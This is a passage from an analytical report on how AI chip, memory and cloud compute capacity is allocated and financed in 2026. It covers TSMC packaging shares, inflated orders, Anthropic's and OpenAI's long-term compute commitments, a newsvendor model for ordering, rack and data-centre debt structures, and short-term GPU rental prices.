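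Technical partnership is harder to measure. The first customers on a new process put up with its early defects and help the foundry find them, which gives them a claim on later capacity. In memory, DIGITIMES's *Memory contracts shift long-term* (2026) explains that HBM increasingly has features specific to one customer, which ties supplier and customer together. Samsung makes the bottom layer of its newest HBM stacks in its own foundry, and told investors in April that more customers wanted to secure memory and foundry capacity together, according to Seok (2026). A designer that orders processors from Samsung might therefore have a better chance of getting memory.

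All these rules favour large, established companies with plenty of cash. Revenue helps a company become one, but only over several years. Suppliers could instead sell places in the queue openly. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, showed that contracts specifying each customer's priority can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market, where prices move constantly. TSMC reportedly charges a premium for extra volume, which is a limited version of selling priority.

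### Who holds TSMC's capacity

According to a DigiTimes supply-chain report, Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging for 2026, more than half of the total, with Broadcom and AMD next (summarised in Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*).

The outside estimates of total capacity allow a rough check. If TSMC's packaging lines grew steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to its target of 140,000 at the end, they could process about 1.26 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's reservation would be 63 to 67 per cent of that, leaving roughly 410,000 to 460,000 wafers for other customers. Nvidia's actual share could be several percentage points higher or lower, because this calculation compares bookings made before the year began with a capacity target.

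Only rankings of customers are available for N3. In September, supply-chain sources told Chen that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, but that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design arm, had gained N3 capacity after Amazon expanded its AI chip projects.

| Designer | CoWoS packaging in 2026 | N3 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 800,000–850,000 wafers reserved, about 65% | one of the two largest users |
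| Broadcom | behind Nvidia, no reliable figure | has secured wafers through 2028, uses N3 for Google's TPUs |
| AMD | behind Nvidia, no reliable figure | uses N3 for parts of the MI400 |
| Amazon | no reliable figure | gained capacity by September |

Amazon's gain shows that customers' shares of capacity can change within a year, even when every line is full. TSMC reportedly adjusted its allocation because customers' orders had changed, which is a response to demand but not an auction. Another customer presumably got less N3 capacity than it had hoped for.

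### Memory contracts

Memory makers have traditionally sold on short terms. Seok explains that Samsung negotiates HBM prices once a year and ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. DIGITIMES reported that the major suppliers were moving to contracts of three to five years by April 2026. It also reported that SK Hynix was in talks with Microsoft and Google, after Samsung had pursued similar deals.

Long contracts protect the supplier only if buyers keep to them. A buyer that has agreed to take 100 units at $1 each in 2029 would save $40 by walking away if the market price had fallen to 60 cents by then. It would gain nothing by leaving if it had to forfeit a $40 deposit. An upfront payment therefore makes the agreement credible and helps finance the plant, and buyers with large cash reserves can offer one most easily.

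All three major memory makers have reportedly sold out their 2027 output of both DRAM and HBM. *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity*, from it-daily, relays one such report from DigiTimes. DigiTimes's unnamed sources did not identify the buyers, but they described several AI and cloud companies competing for more HBM at much higher prices. If all the output really is committed, these companies are bidding for whatever other customers give up.

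SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, so much of the rest is probably sold under one-year deals. A lab or cloud company that finds memory sold out for 2027 can compete again for 2028, though a smaller share of capacity will be open if more buyers sign long contracts before then.

### Why buyers order more than they need

A supplier that fills the same fraction of every order gives its customers a reason to order more than they need. Cachon and Lariviere analysed this rule in a second paper, *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999).

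A foundry can make 100 units. Designer A needs 80 and Designer B needs 60. If both order what they need, the foundry fills 71 per cent of each order, so A gets 57 units and B gets 43. If B instead orders 120, total orders rise to 200 and the foundry fills half of each, so B gets the 60 it needs and A gets only 40. To get the 80 it needs, A would have to order 480, and B would then have to order 720 to get its 60.

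Together the two designers need 140 units and only 100 exist, so no pair of orders satisfies both, and orders keep rising until something stops them. If the foundry refuses any order above 200, both designers order 200 and each gets 50. The foundry receives orders for 400 units, nearly three times what the designers need, and can no longer tell that A needs more than B. If it doubles its capacity to 200 in response, 60 units will have no buyer.

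Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described the same behaviour in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). In their model, buyers limit how much they inflate their orders because they would have to take everything they ordered if supply turned out to be plentiful. One of their examples is the memory chip market of the 1980s, when customers who feared a shortage placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest.

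Suppliers can discourage inflated orders by allocating according to past purchases, which a buyer cannot exaggerate, or by making cancellation expensive. A foundry could also divide its capacity equally and give no customer more than it ordered. In the example, each designer would get 50 units, and neither could gain by asking for more. If B needed only 30, it would get 30 and A would get 70. Cachon and Lariviere show that no allocation rule can both make honest orders worthwhile and maximise the buyers' total profit. Under equal division, for instance, a customer with a far more valuable use for the chips gets no priority.

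Charging a non-refundable deposit on every unit ordered would also discourage buyers from exaggerating their demand. But buyers would then compete for a fixed supply with cash, much as they do under open bidding, and the richest would have the advantage.

It is hard to say how inflated AI orders were in late 2026. Samsung said on its April call that customers worried about shortages were placing orders for 2027 earlier than usual. The same worry can lead customers to order too much, though early orders alone don't show that they did. Faisal reports that Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, said in November that customers had not adjusted their AI chip orders. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because buyers who have inflated their orders have no reason to stop until they think the shortage is ending. TSMC's checks on data-centre construction are better evidence, because a chip designer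 can inflate an order much more easily than its customers can build a data centre.

### From the foundry to the lab

A lab usually pays a cloud company, which pays a chip designer, which pays TSMC. The cloud company and the chip designer each have their own shortage to manage and favour some customers over others.

Suppose Nvidia has 65 per cent of packaging capacity and sells a fifth of its chips to one cloud company, which rents half of them to a lab. The lab gets 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6.5 per cent of the packaged supply. If the lab doubles its budget while Nvidia's and the cloud company's shares stay the same, it can get at most 13 per cent, and only if the cloud company turns away every other tenant. To get more than that, the lab must persuade the cloud company to seek more chips from Nvidia. Nvidia must then agree, and may have to ask TSMC for more packaging capacity.

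Nvidia also allocates by judgement. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that was not ready. A lab whose cloud partner has a data centre ready may therefore get chips before a richer lab whose partner is still waiting for a substation.

A lab can protect itself by using chips from several designers. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's chips, so it benefits from Broadcom's reserved wafers, Annapurna's extra N3 capacity and Nvidia's large share of packaging. Since TSMC makes most of these chips, a gain for one designer may be a loss for another, and Anthropic's total supply will change less than its supply from any one designer. A lab that relied on Nvidia alone would have a claim on the largest allocation but no other supplier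 if Nvidia favoured other customers. OpenAI has reduced that risk by also working with AMD and Broadcom.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

TSMC designs no chips that compete with Nvidia's or Google's, which makes it easier for those companies to trust it with their plans. It does supply a competitor, Intel, which is building up its own foundry and packaging business while remaining one of TSMC's ten largest customers. Wei said he wanted to keep earning money from Intel and also protect TSMC's trade secrets, according to KrASIA.

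Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Nvidia's chips and also design replacements for them. This gives Nvidia a reason to favour cloud companies that don't design their own chips, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which both rent computing capacity to OpenAI. But the three big cloud companies buy too many chips for Nvidia to neglect them.

The conflict is sharpest at Google, which supplies TPU capacity to Anthropic while Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic for customers. Suppose Google rents Anthropic a gigawatt of TPUs for $10 billion a year and keeps $4 billion after costs. Anthropic uses the chips to bring in $15 billion of revenue, including $3 billion from customers who would otherwise have paid Google. If Google would have kept half of that $3 billion as profit, it loses $1.5 billion but still comes out $2.5 billion ahead. Google should refuse the deal only if it could make more than $2.5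 billion in profit by using the chips itself.

A supplier that competes with its customer has the most reason to withhold compute when the customer has the fewest alternatives. When compute is plentiful, Anthropic can rent the gigawatt from someone else, so Google would lose the $3 billion in sales anyway and refusing would only cost it the rent. In a shortage, Anthropic may find no replacement, so refusing could protect Google's sales. The chips may also be worth more to DeepMind.

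So far Google has kept selling to Anthropic, and it even guarantees part of the rent on Anthropic's TPU sites. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it recovers some of what it loses if Anthropic grows stronger. A cloud company that cut off one large customer to help its own products would also frighten its other customers.

Anthropic's leased racks give it some protection, because a separate company owns them and Google cannot simply reassign them to DeepMind. Anthropic's access to the next generation of TPUs is less certain. Google will decide how many go to outside customers, and it could put DeepMind first even if Anthropic has the money and a large revenue lead over OpenAI.

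## Long-term contracts and the problem of forecasting demand

A lab can protect itself against a supplier's later choices by signing for compute before the chips exist. In return, it promises to pay for capacity it may not need. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so the compute it can use in early 2028 depends largely on its forecasts in late 2026.

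### What a lab signs

Anthropic's biggest cloud contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that it owes a minimum amount over the whole term whether or not it uses the capacity. If the minimum were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $7 billion of compute, it would still have to pay the other $3 billion, a payment called a true-up in the contracts.

Anthropic published the minimums for three of these contracts on 2 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads each one evenly over its term:

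| Supplier | Minimum | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. The suppliers deliver capacity in blocks, called tranches, and earn the money only as they deliver. Anthropic can also cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. If a tranche is a year late, cancelling it saves Anthropic the rent, but Anthropic then has to find other chips during a shortage. Late delivery is a real possibility, since Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

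Other contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic has a deal to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's share-offering filing, quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal is worth up to $45 billion, but Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX can take its chips back on the same notice, so the contract gives Anthropic little security of supply.

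### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

By the 2 November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

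After the first year, the bill averages about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion, and compute costs were 58 per cent of revenue. To keep them at that share, Anthropic would need to earn about $200 billion a year over the period, even if it bought no more compute than it had already signed for.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is in agreements that carry termination rights or that start only if certain conditions hold, such as the supplier finding finance, a site and regulatory approval. Only about $4.3 billion of the first year's payments fall under these agreements, so the near-term commitments are firmer. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to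 pay under agreements with no fixed value.

OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders rely on its suppliers' disclosures and on leaks. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing. CGTN (2026) reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend roughly $600 billion through 2030. The two figures may not cover the same years or costs, but the change suggests that OpenAI had no contracts for much of the $1.4 trillion it hoped to spend.

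In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that new cloud deals had again raised OpenAI's projected compute spending, to about $750 billion through 2030. Stan (2026) describes an investor presentation from the same month with a higher figure, $856 billion.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI. That total includes deals where the published number is a ceiling, and most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. The largest are about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimates OpenAI's disclosed deals would cost $614 billion through 2030 if every project ran on schedule, with spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031.

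| Company | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $682 billion, to 2045 | signed, without the termination rights or conditions above |
| Anthropic | $214 billion, to 2045 | signed, but conditional or open to termination |
| Anthropic | $150–175 billion | estimate, outside the total |
| OpenAI | $614 billion, through 2030 | Moerdler's estimate from disclosed contracts |
| OpenAI | about $750 billion, through 2030 | projection |
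| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | Altman's 2025 figure for 30 gigawatts |

Anthropic's $895 billion in disclosed contracts exceeds OpenAI's $750 billion only because it covers 15 more years. Through 2030, OpenAI's contracts are about a third larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI also planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the 11 months to September 2026, by the count Parekh cites, although its revenue was higher than OpenAI's at the time.

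### Amodei's case for caution

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the danger of ordering too much compute. Anthropic had begun the year with about $10 billion of annualised revenue, after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continued, annualised revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Since data centres take a year or two to arrange, Anthropic would have to order enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue long before it knew whether it would earn that much.

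Amodei said that nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and had only $800 billion in revenue. If revenue grew fivefold, it would reach $250 billion a year at the end of 2027, a quarter of the compute bill. The contracts would last about five years. He was confident that very powerful AI would come soon but much less sure how fast customers would adopt it. A lab could therefore go bankrupt if its sales forecast was off by a year, even if it was right about the technology.

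Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of its compute bill for the year starting in October.

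A lab that orders too much can at least use the spare chips for research. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and splits it evenly between research and customers, and each dollar spent on serving customers supports three dollars of revenue. The results depend on demand:

| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Revenue minus compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
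| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Amodei concluded that a lab profits when it underestimates demand and loses money when it overestimates demand. High profits can therefore mean that a lab has too little compute left for research.

Anthropic's results in 2026 support both Amodei's caution about ordering too much compute and the opposite worry about ordering too little. Revenue in the third quarter was 12 times its level a year earlier. The company had ordered too little compute for 2026 and had to buy more at short notice, which cost much more than its long contracts. But revenue rose only 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, or about 4.6-fold a year. That is slightly below the fivefold growth in Amodei's example, so a lab that had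 signed for $1 trillion a year of compute would now be in serious trouble.

### The case for OpenAI's earlier orders

In December 2025, Amodei suggested that some AI companies were taking too much risk with their spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). By then, OpenAI had promised $250 billion to Microsoft alone. Anthropic ended the year with $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started.

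A lab that orders early gets a place in line before suppliers have committed their output, and its order may persuade them to build more. By August 2026, much of 2027's memory was already sold, so a lab that had waited until then could get more chips only if one of its suppliers had the memory or another buyer gave some up.

Running short of compute also reduces a lab's sales beyond that year. Amodei acknowledged that a lab without enough capacity can lose customers to competitors. Some of those customers will build their products around the rival's model and stay with it after the shortage ends.

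In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel made the stronger argument that if Amodei expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners within a few years, Anthropic should buy all the compute it could and use those systems for research, even if outside customers were slow to pay for them. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Raising research from 50 to 70 per cent of a lab's compute allows a model only about 1.4 times as large, and the money might be better spent elsewhere. His reply works well for a lab considered alone but is weaker in a close race, where a slightly better model can win a large share of the customers.

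OpenAI explains its orders more simply in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which says that demand is surging and that OpenAI needs compute, distribution and capital to meet it. The same announcement covers $110 billion of new investment and new compute deals with two of the investors, Amazon and Nvidia. Investors were willing to fund OpenAI's orders before its revenue could pay for them.

OpenAI's orders may also be less dangerous than they appear from the totals, since payments begin only as data centres open. By AIStockWire's count, all $300 billion of Oracle's AI compute contracts are with OpenAI, so Oracle might prefer to renegotiate than to bankrupt its main customer. But OpenAI cannot rely on that. Even after improving its forecast, it expected to burn through $278 billion of cash, according to Stan. The spending has also caused tension between Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar,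 according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by OODA Loop (2026).

OpenAI's early orders probably helped it finish 2025 with more compute than Anthropic, but Anthropic was still able to sign most of its $895 billion of contracts in 2026. So far, ordering late seems to have raised Anthropic's costs and delayed its compute more than it has limited its access to future supply.

### How much to order

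Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many readers will come. Suppose a lab can sign now for compute at a price c per unit. Once it knows its demand, it can buy more at a late price s or rent out spare units for v. The last unit it signs for saves s − c if the lab turns out to need it, and loses c − v if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the lab will not need that unit, it should keep ordering until the expected saving equals the expected loss:

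(1 − p)(s − c) = p(c − v)

which gives

p = (s − c) / (s − v).

The lab should order enough to cover its demand with probability p = (s − c)/(s − v). If c is 1, s is 1.5 and v is 0.6, p is 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent. If there is no late supply, a missing unit costs the lab the money that unit would have earned, so those earnings replace s. With earnings of 2.5 per unit, p rises to 1.5/1.9, or 79 per cent.

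When demand is very uncertain, the difference in the size of the order is large. Suppose a lab thinks its need for compute is equally likely to grow by more or less than fivefold, with one chance in ten of growth below 2.5-fold and one in ten of growth above tenfold. If growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives these orders, with c at 1 throughout:

| Situation | s | v | Probability to cover | Growth to order for |
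|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late compute costs 5% more, spare units rent cheaply | 1.05 | 0.4 | 8% | 2.3-fold |
| Late compute costs 50% more | 1.5 | 0.6 | 56% | 5.4-fold |
| Late compute costs twice as much | 2 | 0.6 | 71% | 6.8-fold |
| No late supply | 2.5 | 0.6 | 79% | 7.7-fold |
| No late supply, spare units rent for nearly full price | 2.5 | 0.9 | 94% | 11.5-fold |

A shortage encourages labs to order compute earlier and in larger amounts. Ordering too little becomes more costly because compute bought late is more expensive or unavailable, while a lab that orders too much loses less because it can more easily rent out its spare chips. This can reinforce itself, since each contract one lab signs leaves less supply for later buyers and gives other labs more reason to sign too.

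The incentive to sign early can reverse quickly. If a lab expects compute to be cheaper later than under a contract signed now, it should not commit to any in advance. A lab that had foreseen the 30 to 40 per cent fall in some chip rents in November 2026 would have waited to buy.

A lab can also commit to buildings and chips separately. Anthropic's filing describes securing data-centre space early and committing to the more expensive chips later. In the financing that Epoch AI studied, lenders provided about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for buildings and up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt for chips, so the building was a little under a quarter of the total. Suppose a lab loses the full 0.24 per unit on a building it doesn't need, and loses 1.5 in profit per unit on a building it needs but doesn't have. It should then secure enough buildings to cover demand with a probability of 1.5/1.74, or 86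 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a contract that includes the chips. This works only if the lab can still get chips when the building is ready.

### The risk of bankruptcy

The formula treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained, which is wrong for a lab that could lose everything. Suppose the last unit ordered adds b to the expected losses from bankruptcy, such as the value of research the company would have to abandon. The probability to cover falls to

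(s − c − b) / (s − v).

With s at 1.5, v at 0.6 and b at 0.2, it drops from 56 to 33 per cent.

How large b is depends mainly on the lab's cash and on what spare compute would rent for in a slump. If each unit in use leaves $1.50 to pay for compute, and compute costs $1 per unit, the most a lab can order without going bankrupt is

(cash + (1.5 − v) × demand) / (1 − v).

A lab that now uses one unit, has $1 of cash and wants to survive if demand grows only 2.5-fold can order up to 8.1 units if it can rent out spare ones for 60 cents each. If its rivals are also renting out spare chips and the rent falls to 20 cents, it can safely order only 5.3. Labs' forecasts are likely to be wrong at the same time, so the lower rent is the safer assumption when planning for low growth. At that rent, the 7.7-unit order that would be best without late supply is too risky.

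With $3 in cash instead of $1, the same lab could order 7.8 units even at the low rent. Money from investors can thus let a lab order as much as it would if bankruptcy were no concern, and a richer lab can take a gamble that would bankrupt a poorer one with the same forecast.

Amodei's rule follows this logic. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Such a rule limits orders to what the company could afford in a bad year, which may be far more compute than it would need that year. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. Together they could cover the next year's commitments twice, even if the company had no revenue, provided it had no other expenses.

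### How revenue becomes credit

Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and had signed contracts for 27 times that amount. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Its revenue matters mainly as backing for the loans other companies take out to build for it.

Epoch AI's case study gives the terms of the $34.5 billion of debt behind the TPU racks that Anthropic leases from AI XPV Platform, and of the loans for the data centres that will hold them. The chip side works as follows:

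1. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, promise the money once Anthropic has committed to the five-year lease.
2. The lenders release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion expected by summer 2027. They therefore never lend far ahead of the equipment that secures the debt.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
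4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt has three parts, also called tranches, which carry different risks:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | senior, Broadcom's backstop |
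| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | senior, Broadcom's backstop |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | junior, no backstop |

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get all the proceeds, and Broadcom would pay them the $15 billion they were still owed. The B lenders would get nothing unless the racks sold for more than $30 billion, or 87 per cent of the total debt, so they are relying almost entirely on Anthropic to keep paying.

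The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI points out that this gap is the most Broadcom's support could be worth to the A2 lenders, because they are also repaid first. On $24 billion of debt, that support is worth at most $660 million a year.

The data-centre side follows the same pattern. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion, before construction began, to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity:

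| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

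At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease as it receives each one. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The debt still carries 7.75 per cent interest, perhaps because Google's support starts only with the lease and lenders face the risk of construction delays until then.

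### Suppliers as investors

Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money directly. Under a separate agreement from March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. A billion dollars of rent paid this way would become a debt of $1.56 billion after five years at 9 per cent, or $1.90 billion at 13 per cent.

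Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so higher revenue gives Anthropic more money to spend on compute. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and its credit facility becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for supplying compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. Amazon accounted for $50 billion and Nvidia for $30 billion of the $110 billion in investment it announced in February 2026. Nvidia had earlier signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion, but Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the $30 billion stake replaced that plan.

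A supplier that takes shares or notes is in effect offering a discount now in exchange for a claim on the lab's future profits. Critics call such deals circular because the money returns to the supplier as sales, although the chips are real. A single failure could cause the supplier several losses. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose sales, the value of its notes and up to $29 billion on its backstop.

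### Whether finance is the limit

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading labs' compute in the near term. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's building programme, and arranged much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. By May, its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, which should make lenders more willing to lend.

Interest is also a small part of the cost. If AI XPV Platform repaid $34.5 billion in equal annual instalments over five years, each would be about $8.2 billion at 6 per cent and $9.6 billion at 12 per cent, so doubling the rate would raise the payments by 17 per cent. A lab earning $15 billion or more per gigawatt could afford the higher payments, so finance becomes a serious limit only when lenders refuse to lend at all.

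There is also support from outside Epoch AI's case. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had secured all the money for its current round of building, including its data centres for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Some of that money came from Oracle's own suppliers.

But Anthropic is a favourable case. Broadcom backs 87 per cent of the TPU debt, so the deal is better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom than in a young AI lab. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's prices, the chips alone could cost close to $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of that to give lenders the same protection. It is doubtful that any supplier could back that much, so later lenders would have to rely much more on the labs themselves.

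Smaller suppliers are the weakest point. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of them depend on outside finance and may deliver late, or not at all, if that money becomes scarce or expensive. Moerdler sees the same risk in specialised cloud companies that borrow at high rates and need steady rents, especially once the shortage eases. Higher borrowing costs were already among the reported reasons for November's fall in chip rents.

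Epoch AI's conclusion looks right for compute arriving in 2027, for both Anthropic and OpenAI, because investors and lenders have already committed much of the money and the chips are harder to find. For 2029 and later, whether the conclusion holds depends on revenue continuing to grow several-fold. The clearest sign that finance had become the limit would be suppliers starting to cancel conditional contracts because they could not borrow.

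## Short-term compute and capacity rented from rivals

Newly ordered compute takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, so a lab that sells more than it forecast has to rent chips that are already running, get more out of the ones it has, or turn away some demand. Anthropic did all three in 2026, and its accounts show part of the cost.

### Renting at short notice

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77 per cent, to $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). About $5.0 billion of that paid for compute under short-term commitments. In its filing, Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

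From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending rose by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of compute came with $1.26 of new revenue. Its average revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, by Sacra's figures. Some of the extra compute went to research, so these ratios understate what Anthropic earned per dollar spent on the chips that served customers.

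Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, which the company blames mainly on short-term compute. Compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. That alone would have cut the margin by ten points, so Anthropic's other adjusted costs must have fallen by about six cents per dollar.

In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. The adjusted margin excludes this charge and stock-based pay, so the charge did not cause the four-point fall. It does explain the operating loss of $567 million that Nolan reports. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 per cent of revenue, almost the same as the second quarter's 8.4 per cent if that quarter had no such charge. Stock-based pay took a smaller share of revenue than before, which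 hid the effect of more expensive compute on the operating margin.

Anthropic does not publish the price difference between short-term and multi-year compute. Its effect on the third quarter would depend on the size of the premium:

| Short-term price, as a multiple of the multi-year price | Premium within the $5.0 billion | Adjusted margin without the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $1.2 billion | 22% |
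| 1.5 | $1.7 billion | 25% |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | 30% |
| 3 | $3.3 billion | 35% |

Anthropic could not have earned the margins in the last column, because no cheaper capacity was ready in time. It could pay the premium, serve fewer customers, or take chips away from its researchers.

### Rents on GPUs

Most of the chips that labs can rent at short notice are GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes. The data company Ornn publishes an index of what renters actually pay for them. The table combines the spring figures from Tunguz (2026) with the November figures from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), which reposts a Chinese news agency's report. The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls in that report.

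| Nvidia chip, price per hour | Early March | Late April | Autumn peak | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (previous generation) | $2.03 | $3.15 | $7.77 | $6.53 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $2.31 | $4.95 | $9.95 | $9.07 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | – | – | $14.30 | $10.87 |

Renting an eight-chip B200 server cost about $160,000 a year at March's rate and $640,000 at late November's. The H200's rent more than tripled in under nine months, even after the November fall. That rise is more surprising, because chips usually get cheaper to rent as they age.

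Prices for the H100, which is older still, are harder to establish. According to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide to rental indexes, Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 in the spring and then dropped to $2.63 by late May, while a competing index from Silicon Data rose gently to $2.64 over the same period. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October renters were paying $2.74 on one transaction index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Even the lower figure is 40 per cent above the $1.95 that Epoch AI used for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024.

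An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so if one rented at $2.74 and the other at more than $6 in the same autumn, the indexes probably cover different kinds of deal. Rents clearly rose for both chips, but the estimated increase depends heavily on the index.

### Outbidding other tenants

A cloud company normally cannot end a customer's lease early. A lab that wants the chips has to bid for them when the lease ends, or rent new capacity before others do. A start-up that earns $8 from each hour of a B200 could afford April's hourly rent of $4.95 but not November's $9.07. When it gives up its chips, a lab that earns more from them can rent them.

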